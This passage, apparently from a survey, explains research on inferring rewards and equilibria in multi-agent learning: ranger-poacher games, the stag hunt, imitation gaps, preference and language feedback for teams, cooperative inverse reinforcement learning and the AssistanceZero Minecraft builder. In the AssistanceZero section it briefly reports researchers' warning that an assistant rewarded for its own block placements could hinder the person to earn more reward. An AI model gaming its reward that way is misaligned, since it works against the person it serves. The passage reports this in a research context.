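Any reward can be written as a weighted sum if each combination of actions has its own feature. For Lobéké, this would mean 23 × 23 = 529 unknown weights instead of three. Since the lower bound depends on the ratio of weights to observations, keeping that ratio the same would take about 176 times as much data. Much of what the algorithm achieves with 1,600 observations therefore depends on knowing the features.

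The guarantee also requires a warm-up phase, in which the leader follows a schedule of exploratory policies computed in advance. It makes the first estimates accurate enough for the rest of the proof. Its length is roughly proportional to

η S exp(2ηS) × (number of follower options) × d²

where S is an upper limit on the size of the weights. The exponential comes from followers who rarely deviate from their favourite option. If a poacher chooses between two places and picks one of them 99% of the time, each observation carries only about a 25th of the information it would carry if he were undecided. For Lobéké, where η is about 2.2 and S at least 1.2, the expression comes to nearly 100,000 observations, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The researchers used 50 warm-up observations or none and found that it made little difference. So the algorithm can work without a long warm-up,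 but the theorem doesn't explain why it worked here.

The algorithm also assumes that the poachers know the rangers' new policy in each round. Poachers would need time to notice that patrols had changed from half on foot to mostly on foot. If the rangers switched policies every day, 1,600 rounds would take more than four years, and the poachers might never know the current frequencies. If the rangers switched once a season, they could try only a few policies. The algorithm also needs to see every choice the poachers make, but rangers may miss poaching in places they don't patrol. The measure of success covers only the final patrols, not the animals lost while the rangers try different policies.

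The game is one-shot, so nothing carries over from one round to the next, and poaching today doesn't reduce the number of elephants tomorrow. The follower also doesn't look ahead. A poacher who did, and who realised the rangers were learning, might avoid his favourite place for a while to mislead them. Bergerault and colleagues leave games that develop over time as an open problem. A leader in such a game would have to choose which situations to explore as well as which policies to try.

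### Why one equilibrium is not enough

A researcher observing a Markov game from outside often can't choose anyone's policy and sees only one equilibrium. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) describes what can be learned from that equilibrium in terms of the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the observed policies would be an equilibrium.

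In the stag hunt, for example, two hunters each decide whether to hunt a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare, which one can catch alone. A researcher sees both hunt the stag. The table gives one hunter's reward for each combination of choices, under the true rewards and two alternatives. The other hunter's rewards are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Stag, partner stag | Stag, partner hare | Hare, partner stag | Hare, partner hare |
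|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alternative A | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Alternative B | 2 | −1 | 2 | −10 |

Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium in all three cases, because neither hunter would gain by switching to a hare. Observing this equilibrium only lets us compare the rewards in the first and third columns. It gives no information about the other two, which determine what a hunter should do when his partner hunts a hare. Under the true rewards, he should hunt a hare too, since a hare is worth 1 and a failed stag hunt is worth nothing. Under alternative A, he should keep hunting the stag. Under alternative B, both hunters do very badly if they both hunt hares, and there are new equilibria in which one hunts a hare while the other hunts the stag.

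This problem is milder in single-agent inverse reinforcement learning because all of an agent's optimal policies are equally good for it, whereas a game's equilibria can differ in value. In the true game, for example, it is also an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt hares, but each then gets 1 instead of 3.

Freihaut and Ramponi consider requiring a reward function to fit all the equilibria of the original game. That requirement would exclude the alternatives in the table, but the researcher would have to know every equilibrium, and computing even one is intractable in general.

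Their more practical remedy is entropy regularisation, which gives each agent a bonus for varying its choices and leads to softmax behaviour. Suppose the hunters have response sensitivities of 0.5 and 1. The less sensitive one then hunts the stag 78% of the time and the other 89%. If the researcher knows the sensitivities and assumes that the hunters share the same rewards, she can infer from these two figures that the stag is better by about 3 when the partner hunts it, and the hare is better by about 1 when the partner hunts hares. This rules out both alternatives. The absolute level of the rewards remains unknown, but it doesn't affect what the hunters do.

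Freihaut and Ramponi also rely on regularisation to leave only one equilibrium, so that it no longer matters which one the researcher sees. Regularisation achieves this in the example only because the hunters' choices are random enough. If both hunters responded ten times as sharply, there would be one equilibrium in which they nearly always hunt the stag and another in which they nearly always hunt hares.

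The example also works because the hunters share the same rewards. Each faces a partner with a different mix of choices, so together their choices give two equations about one set of rewards. Without this assumption, a hunter's behaviour reveals only how much better the stag is on average against his own partner's mix. The rangers had the same difficulty with even patrols. Freihaut and Ramponi show that this limit applies to regularised Markov games in general, where researchers can recover at most an action's average reward, given how the other agent usually behaves.

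Full identification requires more structure. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it is possible to recover rewards up to a constant if each reward splits into a part for each player's action,

r(s, a, b) = r₁(s, a) + r₂(s, b).

This condition is too restrictive for the park. It would mean a patrol reduces a poacher's payoff by the same amount wherever he hunts, so in a one-shot game his best hunting ground would not depend on the patrols. In the Lobéké model, patrols matter only through the product of coverage and value, which doesn't split in this way.

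Estimating the feasible set also takes many samples. The number in Freihaut and Ramponi's guarantee grows with the number of combinations of actions, which is 100 for two players with ten actions each and 100,000 for five. In the regularised case, it also grows with the fourth power of 1/p, where p is a lower limit on how often the players use their rarest actions, so halving p multiplies the number of samples by 16.

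### Measuring whether learned policies hold up

When the purpose of learning rewards is to compute policies for several agents, a researcher needs to know whether those policies would survive contact with agents who pursue their own interests. Freihaut and Ramponi use the Nash imitation gap, which is

the largest value, over all agents i, of Vᵢ(best policy for i, learned policies for the others) − Vᵢ(learned policies for all)

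where Vᵢ is agent i's expected total under the true rewards. It is the most that any one agent could gain by abandoning its learned policy while the others keep theirs. It is zero exactly when the learned policies are an equilibrium.

For example, suppose a learner sent both Ana and Ben over the bridge every morning. Each trip would take 30 minutes, and either driver could save 10 minutes by switching to the ring road, so the gap would be 10 minutes. A policy with a large gap is exploitable because someone can gain by departing from what the learner expects.

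The rangers' loss differs from the Nash gap, which holds the other agents' policies fixed, whereas a leader has to consider how the follower will react. Bergerault and colleagues therefore consider the Nash gap suitable for opponents who don't adapt and Stackelberg sub-optimality better for those who do.

### Copying experts instead of inferring their rewards

If expert rangers are available, a learner could copy them without inferring what anyone wants. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which records how often an expert takes each action in each state and reproduces those frequencies. This method doesn't use rewards, so their ambiguity does no harm as long as the copy behaves like the expert in every state it might reach.

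*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) proves that copying is safe in this sense when the experts play an equilibrium, their demonstrations visit every state, and the learner exactly matches how often each state and action occur together. The copy is then the same equilibrium. Matching only how often the experts visit each state is not enough. In one of the paper's games, two agents share a reward, and a bad copy visits each of three states as often as the experts do. The experts average a reward of 2/3 per step, but the copy averages −1 because it uses different actions to move between the states.

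A learner has more trouble with states that the experts never visit. Suppose expert rangers defend a salt lick so well that no poacher goes near it. The records contain no encounters there, so a learner that copies the rangers has no examples of how to respond to one. As long as the poachers stay away, the copy does exactly as well as the experts. But a poacher who tries the salt lick, which would have been a mistake against the experts, may find it undefended. The fixed data in the firefighter simulation had similar gaps, but here an opponent has a reason to look for them.

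*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano et al., 2025) uses a three-state game to prove that no algorithm can guarantee a small Nash gap if it learns only from demonstrations of equilibrium play. One player decides at the start whether to enter a contest that an expert opponent would win on average. At equilibrium this player never enters, so the demonstrations never show how the expert would play the contest. For any such algorithm and any number of steps H, some version of the game has an expected gap of at least (H − 1)/60, even with unlimited data.

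*Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) showed that copying can fail if the data miss states that a player could reach by a best response to an expert, even when the learner knows exactly how actions lead to new states. It left open whether covering those states would be enough. In the three-state game, the data cover them and copying still fails, because a move that is bad against the expert can be good against the copy. The data therefore also have to cover states that players would reach only by exploiting an imperfect copy.

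Copying comes with a much better guarantee when every expert has a dominant strategy, meaning a policy that is best whatever the others do. Let ε be the copying error, which adds up the differences between the copy's and the expert's action probabilities, averages them over the states the experts visit, and takes the worst agent's figure. For n agents, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr prove that

Nash gap ≤ 2nε / (1 − γ)²

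where γ is the discount factor and rewards lie between −1 and 1. With two agents, a discount factor of 0.9 and a copying error of 0.01, no agent can gain more than 4, compared with a maximum conceivable gain of 20. With a discount factor of 0.99 the bound rises to 400, which is useless because no agent could gain more than 200 anyway. Long games therefore need very accurate copies even under this favourable assumption.

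Rangers, poachers and commuters don't have dominant strategies, because the best patrol, hunting ground or route depends on what others do. For such games, the bound has an extra term for how far an agent's best response can move when the others' policies change slightly. In the worst games, a tiny copying error can reverse the best response. Entropy regularisation may help too, because it makes responses change more gradually, but someone still has to work out the extra term for each game.

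### Asking the experts

A learner can fill the gaps in its data if it can ask the experts what they would do in states they normally avoid. The earlier study by Freihaut and colleagues introduced a method called MURMAIL, which trains an opponent to reach states where the copy and the expert differ most and then queries the expert there. The number of queries in its guarantee grows with the eighth power of the required accuracy, so halving the permitted Nash gap multiplies that number by 256.

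Their follow-up replaced it with MAIL-WARM, which needs only four times as many. While one expert keeps to its policy, the algorithm trains the other player to reach each state in turn, regardless of the real rewards. It records what the expert does along the way, repeats the process with the roles swapped, and then copies the experts from these broader records.

Freihaut and colleagues compared the methods in a race between two agents to a corner of a three-by-three grid, a game with 72 states. The Nash gap of behavioural cloning stayed roughly constant as the amount of data increased. Both interactive methods reduced the gap with more queries to the experts, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer of them. Cloning can be more efficient than MURMAIL in games where the experts' ordinary play already covers the relevant states. But this coverage is hard to calculate even for a small grid, so a researcher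 may not know in advance whether cloning will work.

Interactive methods require experts to cooperate and someone to control both sides of the game. Rangers could tell a learner how they would respond to a poacher at the salt lick, or stage an exercise with a colleague playing the poacher. But they can't control where real poachers go in order to complete a data set. Bergerault and colleagues chose the leader-and-follower model partly because the learner controls only its own side.

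A copied strategy also reflects the goals of the experts it was copied from. If park managers prioritize a different area, patrols copied from their best rangers will still protect the old one. To plan new patrols, the rangers have to predict where poachers will go in response, which requires estimating what the poachers want.

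## Learning team goals from comparisons of joint behaviour

Few people could control five robots at once to demonstrate how they should clear a warehouse together, but many could watch two recordings and say in which one the team did better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues asked in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) when such judgments contain enough information to learn what several agents want and how they should act.

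The setting is offline, so the learner can't run new trials or ask further questions. It receives a fixed set of joint trajectories, which record every agent's actions, and comparisons between pairs of them. From this data it has to estimate the agents' rewards and then find an equilibrium. The simulated firefighter example showed that a learner can predict held-out preferences well from fixed data and still produce useless policies. With several agents, the data also has to show what each agent could gain by changing its behaviour alone.

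### Why good joint play is not enough

Suppose two rival bakeries can each open at six or at eight. The records cover only days when both opened at the same time, and on those days they split the customers evenly. The table describes two towns that fit these records.

| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Both open at six | 50% each | 50% each |
| Both open at eight | 50% each | 50% each |
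| One opens at six, the other at eight | All customers go to the earlier one | All customers go to the later one |

In the first town people buy from whoever opens first, so the only equilibrium is for both bakeries to open at six. In the second town people wait for fresher bread, and the only equilibrium is for both to open at eight. The records include days when both open at six and days when both open at eight, but owners in either town would judge these days equally good, so a learner can't work out which town it is in from more records of the same kind. Whichever of the two hours it recommends will be wrong in one of the towns. Tossing a coin for each bakery doesn't help, because an owner in either town could then gain 25 percentage points by always choosing the better hour.

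Observing the bakeries on a few days when they opened at different times would answer the question. Zhang and colleagues use two games in the same way to prove that examples of equilibrium play are not enough in general.

### Covering solo deviations

The bakeries' records include no solo deviations, in which one agent changes its behaviour while the others do not. A learner needs evidence about these deviations to recognise an equilibrium, but it does not need evidence about several agents changing at once.

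Comparing a joint action only with its solo deviations, in which one agent changes its action, takes far less data than comparing all joint actions. Five agents with ten actions each have 10⁵ = 100,000 possible joint actions in a single state. Each agent has nine alternatives to its current action, so one joint action and its solo deviations total 1 + 5 × 9 = 46. A sixth agent would raise the number of possible joint actions to a million, but would raise the smaller total only to 55.

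Zhang and colleagues prove their main result for linear Markov games, in which each agent's reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of known features of the state and the joint action. They assume that judgments follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the data cover an equilibrium and every deviation from it by a single agent, an algorithm can find policies whose Nash gap shrinks towards zero as the number of comparisons grows. But if the data cover only the equilibrium, no algorithm can guarantee this for every game.

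Without the assumption that the relevant features are known, the learner can give every joint action its own feature, but it then has 100,000 unknown rewards per state in the example above. It can still learn an equilibrium from the smaller set of comparisons, but it has little basis for predicting anything outside that set.

The impossibility result also depends on agents having different interests. If all five robots want the same thing, the team's best joint policy is an equilibrium, because any change that benefited one robot would benefit the whole team, and no change can improve on the best policy. The team then resembles a single agent that chooses all five actions. In principle, a cautious learner that avoids behaviour it has little evidence about needs data on only the best joint policy, as long as the comparisons also show how good that policy is.

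For games in general, *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), which allows for some corrupted labels, describes coverage of solo deviations as necessary and sufficient for meaningful guarantees. It adds that full coverage of joint behaviour is rarely possible. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) points out that checking even the smaller requirement is circular, since a researcher has to know the equilibrium to tell whether the data are sufficient to find it. That paper instead ties its coverage condition to a reference policy that the researcher already knows.

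### What human raters would have to judge

Ordinary records of a competent team contain few cases in which one robot behaves differently while the others act as usual. To collect more, somebody would have to make each robot deviate in turn, and some of these trials would be pointless or dangerous outside a simulator.

The judgments would also be hard to make. If one robot's change of action alters the reward by 0.2, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters will choose the better trajectory 55% of the time. Estimating that percentage to within five points takes almost 400 answers, or more than 17,000 for the 45 solo deviations in one state. A linear model needs fewer answers because it can combine evidence from different states, but only if its features are right. If the agents want different things, raters also have to judge each pair from every agent's point of view.

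People may be less consistent than the model assumes. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) collected feedback from 50 evaluators who watched a single agent, and found that the same person could give very different feedback on nearly identical stretches of behaviour. Such inconsistency would make it hard for a learner to detect one robot's small contribution.

### Experiments with computed judgments

Zhang and colleagues avoided these problems by calculating the preference labels from the true rewards. They used four simulated environments. In Spread, agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Reference, two agents must share information to reach their targets, because each lacks some of the information it needs. Tag is a chase, and the fourth environment is a version of Overcooked.

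The data sets contained either 38,400 or 960 trajectories, with ten times as many compared pairs. At ten seconds per pair, a person would need more than 1,000 hours to label the larger sets and about 27 hours for the smaller ones.

They trained the same algorithm on data sets that ranged from pure expert play to mixtures with solo deviations and weaker play. Adding solo deviations clearly helped only in Overcooked. The theorem concerns what an algorithm can guarantee in the worst game, so this result doesn't contradict it. Shared goals may explain why the deviations made little difference in Spread and Reference, but Overcooked players share a score too. The deviations may have helped in Overcooked by providing contrast. If one chef stops cooperating and no soup arrives, comparing that team with a successful one is more informative than comparing two successful teams.

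The researchers also added a penalty to reward learning. A comparison concerns a whole trajectory, so a model can explain it by giving a huge reward to one step and almost nothing to the rest. A policy then gets little guidance on most steps. The penalty grows with the squared difference between the predicted rewards of neighbouring steps,

Σ (r̂ at step t + 1 − r̂ at step t)²

and so favours a reward that changes gradually. It improved results in Spread and Reference but not in Tag or Overcooked. The difference makes sense, because agents in the first two environments earn more as they move closer to a landmark, whereas catching someone or serving a soup produces a sudden reward. The penalty therefore helps when the assumption behind it is true, and with real preferences a researcher might not know whether it is.

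Larger teams caused a more serious failure. The learned policies got worse as agents were added, and with seven agents they did worse than random play. The missing solo deviations may not be the only reason. If each agent has five actions, going from three agents to seven raises the number of joint actions in a state from 125 to 78,125, while the number made up of one joint action and its solo deviations rises only from 13 to 29. A learner also has to work out which of the seven agents made a trajectory good or bad.

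### Which agent deserves the credit

Suppose in one clip a chef chops an onion, which earns the team 1 point, while another serves the wrong dish, which loses the team 1 point. In a second clip, both chefs stand still. Both clips total 0, so a rater has no reason to prefer either, and the comparison doesn't show that chopping onions is useful. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) identifies this cancellation as a weakness of methods that rank the team's behaviour as a whole. To address it, the paper proposes using a language model to break the team's ranking down into a separate ranking for each agent.

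More comparisons can solve the problem if the chefs' actions vary independently, because in some clips the first chef will chop an onion while the second does nothing wrong. But the evidence about each agent's contribution becomes weaker as the team grows, because the other agents' contributions obscure it. If a team's score is the sum of equally variable, independent contributions, one agent accounts for a third of the variation in a team of three and a tenth in a team of ten.

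Agents who have trained together don't vary their actions independently. If one chef chops whenever the other fetches a plate, no number of comparisons will show how much each action contributes to the result, much as observing a single equilibrium left the hunters' rewards ambiguous. Solo deviations help here too, because a clip in which only one chef changes what she does can isolate her contribution.

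### A separate judge for each agent

Raters could instead judge the agents one at a time. Some methods ask raters which agent in a team contributed more, but this makes little sense when one agent sends directions and another follows them. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) give each agent its own teacher, who compares two trajectories by how well that agent did in each. Their method, MAGPIE, uses the Bradley-Terry model to learn one reward function per agent and trains the team on the sum of these rewards.

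MAGPIE performed about as well as an algorithm trained on the true rewards. It closely matched that algorithm in a task where a stationary speaker tells a listener which landmark to approach, and finished slightly behind in Spread. But these teams had only two or three agents, and the teachers were programs that scored each agent on measures such as how close it came to its landmark and how often it collided. Writing a scoring rule for each agent is close to designing a reward by hand, which learning from preferences is supposed to make unnecessary.

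The theory assumes that a teacher prefers an agent's new behaviour exactly when the change improves the expected result for the whole team. A teacher who could always judge this correctly would already have solved the credit problem. Mu and colleagues also assume that when an agent improves by its own teacher's standard, the other agents together don't lose more than it gains.

Their simulated phone factory shows how this could fail. Three agents set the speeds of successive production stages, and each stage has limited room for unfinished phones. A teacher who cares about the first stage's output might approve of a speed that overwhelms the second. Mu and colleagues add a penalty when the trajectory a teacher prefers has a lower estimated total team reward than the alternative. This makes the learned rewards more consistent by moving the estimated team total towards the teacher's preference.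 But if the teacher has overlooked the second stage, the learned team reward is more likely to fail to account for it too.

Raters can take some of these side effects into account if they watch an agent together with those nearby. In *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), each rater compares the behaviour of an agent and its neighbours within a fixed number of network links. If the robots form a line and the limit is two links, a rater watches at most five robots, however long the line is. This keeps the task manageable, but a rater will miss harm that appears further away. *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning* (2025) takes a related approach for swarms of uncrewed boats, where feedback can be about one boat, a comparison between boats, or the whole team.

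### Written comments instead of comparisons

Someone who watches a kitchen team fail can often say what went wrong and who should fix it, but choosing between two clips conveys neither. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used written comments in *M3HF* to train three simulated chefs to chop vegetables, combine them on a plate and deliver the salad. Each chef could see only the area around it.

Training paused after every 5,000 episodes, and a person watched videos of the team and wrote a comment. GPT-4o, a language model, then worked out which chefs the comment was about and turned it into a reward by filling in a template. For example, one comment said that the red chef should be responsible for getting the onion. The resulting reward was

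−(distance between the red chef and the onion)

so the chef earned more by moving closer. Other templates reward a particular action, such as chopping, or a particular state of an object. The system added each new reward to the original task reward in a weighted sum and gradually reduced the weight of older comments. If the team's score on the original task rose after a comment, the newest reward gained weight, and otherwise it lost weight.

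The team received at most five rounds of comments during training. Wang and colleagues don't say who wrote them, how many people took part or how much they knew about the game, so it is hard to judge whether other people's comments would work as well.

The table gives average scores for the hardest recipe in a divided kitchen, where the chefs have to pass things across a counter. A correct salad earns 200 points.

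| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Feedback only at the start | 43.1 |
| Comments used without sorting them by agent or adjusting weights | 45.3 |
| Language model and templates, without adjusting weights | 68.7 |
| Full method | 102.7 |

Without comments, the same learning algorithm reached only 27.4 by the end of training. Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues report 164.8 for the full method after 400 of the 1,000 training iterations, on what appears to be the same task. The lower figure may be an average over training, but they don't explain the difference.

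The poor result for feedback given only at the start suggests that people need to see the team's mistakes before they can correct them. The researchers also tried three bonuses that they wrote in advance. A simple bonus for picking up or chopping ingredients brought the score to 94.9 by the end of training, but the two designed to encourage better coordination brought it to only about 34. They observed that such bonuses could lead several chefs to crowd around the same object, which a person watching the video can respond to by giving the chefs different jobs.

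To test bad feedback, the researchers simulated a comment that the team had successfully made two salads and had nothing to improve, when it had coordinated badly. The final score was slightly below that of the algorithm without comments. This was a mild test because the comment contained no harmful instruction. The researchers also replaced the human observer with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, which tended to give vague advice such as "improve coordination" and brought little benefit.

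The templates calculate rewards from the current situation and action, so people can't easily use them to ask the chefs to take turns at the chopping board, because whose turn it is depends on who used it last. A chef can also earn the highest possible reward from a distance template by picking up the onion and keeping it, so the original task reward and later comments have to discourage this.

More importantly for value learning, the system is given the goal in advance, as the original score, and uses that score to set how much weight each comment gets. Suppose a person asks the chefs to stop getting in each other's way, even if the salads take longer. The score falls, and the system gives the request less weight. The experiments therefore show that a few comments can help a team reach a goal that somebody has already written down, but not that a team can learn what people want from comments.

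### Larger teams

Wang and colleagues also tested their method by training a team of five in simulated football. The human observer typically watched a minute of play and suggested changes such as running into space. The team won more often than teams trained with the standard algorithms and did better on most other measures, including shot quality.

Researchers have applied learning from comparisons to larger teams, but without human raters. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, found no data sets of human preferences for multi-agent reinforcement learning, so they made their own comparisons of battles in the video game StarCraft II, with 2,000 pairs of trajectories per task. For one set of labels, they preferred the trajectory from the more skilled group of software players. For another, they gave GPT-4o a description of both battles and asked it to choose.

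Their algorithm learns policies directly from the comparisons, without first fitting a separate reward function. It divides credit among the agents by representing the team's expected future reward as a weighted sum of values for individual agents. It also keeps the learned policies close to behaviour in the data. The table shows the percentage of battles won with GPT-4o's labels. Figures in brackets are for behavioural cloning, which copies the preferred trajectories.

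| Army | 5 against 5 | 10 against 10 | 20 against 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 61.5 (48.4) | 61.1 (46.3) | 64.5 (48.4) |
| Terran | 43.0 (31.1) | 33.2 (25.8) | 24.4 (14.5) |
| Zerg | 40.8 (31.1) | 37.9 (31.4) | 31.1 (22.9) |

The algorithm still outperformed cloning as the armies grew, although two of the three armies won less often. So the collapse at seven agents in the earlier experiments is not inevitable. But the agents in each army share a goal, so solo deviations matter less than they would among rivals. The data also mixed poor, medium and expert play, so many of the compared pairs differed clearly in quality.

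Bui and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs many comparisons, which will be a problem when people have to supply them. Human raters would also have less information than GPT-4o, which received every unit's health, shields and position as text. A person watching 20 units fight 23 on screen couldn't keep track of all that.

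## Scaling to many possible goals: an assistant that builds in Minecraft

People usually want help before anyone has collected thousands of comparisons from them. A kitchen helper has to work out which dish the cook is making while he chops the vegetables for it, and the cook may do things in an unusual order so that he can tell sooner. Researchers model this situation as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the person knows. The assistant starts with a probability for each reward function the person might have and updates these probabilities as it watches her.

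*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the game for one person and one robot. The paper points out that a robot that simply adopted the reward function it learned from someone's morning routine would try to get coffee for itself, whereas the robot in the game tries to get coffee for the person.

### Why a person might teach

In the simplest example, a person makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ, but the robot doesn't know θ.

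Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, while a robot that sees one of each will make 50 of both, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 now but gains her 4.1 later. In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is based on the assumption that she ignores the robot, so it would give an estimate of exactly 0.5 for θ when she makes one of each.

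Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people who steered a robot around a grid to show it which places they liked. The robot learned more from simulated people who chose their routes to be informative than from those who went straight to the best place and stayed there.

### From a few recipes to billions of states

Solving the game means finding the best pair of policies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed how to turn this into a single-agent planning problem with hidden information. But the planner has to consider every rule the person could follow, and each rule specifies an action for every possible goal. With three actions and six goals, there are 3⁶ = 729 rules at each step.

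Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) avoided this search in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Because the person knows her own goal, a planner can directly calculate her best response to each robot plan it considers. They tested the idea on a cooking game in which a person and a robot each add an ingredient or wait, and only the person knows the recipe. With two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. The old method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one took 0.31 seconds with six recipes. An approximate version handled a game with about 10¹⁰ states.

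The solutions included signals that nobody had programmed. In one game, the robot starts with meat, which both soup and a sandwich need. A person who wants soup then adds tomatoes, while a person who wants a sandwich does nothing. Waiting wastes her turn, but if she added bread, the robot couldn't tell which dish she wanted.

The robot did well only with people who taught it. In simulations with four recipes, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the person chose her actions to inform the robot, about 70% when she acted as if alone, and about 40% when she also made mistakes. In a pilot study with 12 people, a robot that expected teaching succeeded more often than one that didn't, but only with five recipes, not with two, three or four. The researchers call the study very preliminary, and had told participants which robot expected teaching.

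### A house the assistant cannot see

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) report that earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Their *AssistanceZero* used a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, following a transparent blueprint that only she can see. The assistant sees the blocks and her actions, and the two cannot talk. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. At each step, each player can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. The houses come from a data set of structures people built when asked to build any house they liked.

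The shared reward for an action is how much it reduces the number of blocks that someone still has to place or break to match the blueprint. A correct action earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1.

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if good results follow them. The assistant easily learned to build a house from a blueprint it could see. When it couldn't see the blueprint, most of its early guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. It did slightly better when the researchers rewarded it only for blocks it placed itself, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant could then earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

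### Predicting the house and searching ahead

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero needs to know the rules and the score, whereas an assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks she wants. The new network therefore has four outputs:

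- how promising each of the assistant's actions looks
- how much future reward to expect
- which kind of block, if any, the blueprint has in each cell
- what the person will do next

To choose an action, the system simulates possible futures. In each simulation, it tries a promising or little-explored action, samples the person's action from its predictions, works out the resulting state and estimates the reward. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before, where the network estimates the remaining reward. After 100 simulations, it favours the actions it explored most. Training then adjusts the network so that its choices are closer to the search's, and so that it better predicts the true blueprint and the person's actual actions.

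The system predicts ten probabilities for each of 1,100 cells, or 11,000 numbers in all, so it never has to list 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. If it gives a cell a 70% chance of holding stone and a 30% chance of being empty, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. This works because the reward counts blocks one at a time. It would not work if a block's value depended on the rest of the house, as a roof's depends on walls that can hold it up.

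In one further test, a network without memory of earlier steps did not help the builder, presumably because her past actions are the main clue to the blueprint. In another, removing the search after training made no difference, so the search had helped by training the network.

### Where the simulated builder came from

An assistant that learns by trial and error needs far more practice than people could give it. Judging by its settings, AssistanceZero trained for about eight million steps, all with a simulated builder. Laidlaw and colleagues based their simulated builders on only 18 recorded games by five people. In half of the games the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the blueprint.

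They compared eight human models. Two were reinforcement learning agents that tried to finish the house as efficiently as possible and used no human data. Three imitated the recorded players. The last three used piKL, which starts from an imitation model and searches for actions that earn more reward while staying close to what people do. The table shows one model of each main type. Prediction error (cross-entropy) is higher when a model gives a lower probability to the actions people took.

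| Human model | Prediction error, person alone | Prediction error, person with helper | House completed in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, no human data | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% |
| Imitation plus search (piKL) | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% |
| Real people | | | 80% |

The efficient agents built too fast and predicted people poorly. The imitators predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, because their small errors accumulated. Imitation plus search came closest to people's overall pace. This was partly by design, because the researchers tuned the balance between imitation and search.

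They then trained an assistant with each human model and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with piKL builders generally did best, and those trained with the efficient agents did worst. The choice of human model therefore affected performance, even with the same algorithm and houses. They tested only one of these assistants with real people, so the study doesn't show how much the choice matters outside simulation.

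The chosen model also differs from the person in the original theory. Its search assumes that the assistant will do nothing, so the search gives it no reason to signal as the cook does by waiting. The model can teach the assistant only by imitating people in the recorded games, and only nine of those games included a helper. Assuming an inactive assistant may also explain why the model predicts people less well when they have a helper, which is the situation it has to represent in training.

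### Comparisons with other training methods

Laidlaw and colleagues built two assistants for comparison, using methods that resemble common ways of training language models. For the first, the pretrained assistant, they generated 10,000 games with an imitation model and trained a network to predict the builder's next action without seeing the blueprints. Like an autocomplete tool, it acts when it is confident about what she would do. For the second, they fine-tuned this network on the recorded actions of the experienced human helper, trying 540 combinations of settings. The table also includes the best version of PPO. "Builder's actions" counts blocks that the simulated person placed or broke.

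| Simulated builder | Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | |
| Imitation | PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| piKL | None | 90.0% | 245 | |
| piKL | Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| piKL | Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| piKL | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

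AssistanceZero saved the simulated piKL builder about 27% of its actions, while the other two assistants saved it about 2%. Some of this advantage comes from the set-up. AssistanceZero was trained with the same builder used to test it, whereas only nine of the fine-tuned assistant's training games included a helper.

The researchers present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but they didn't test whether assistance games work better. They explain that raters would struggle to judge single actions, because more than half are usually movements. Raters could instead compare longer clips, as they did for Christiano and colleagues.

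### Sixteen people and their helpers

The study with real participants removes the first of these advantages, because none of the assistants had trained with those people. Each of the 16 participants received a different house that the assistants had not seen in training. They built it once for practice and then four more times: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. The order varied between participants because people get faster at building the same house. Nobody told them which helper they had.

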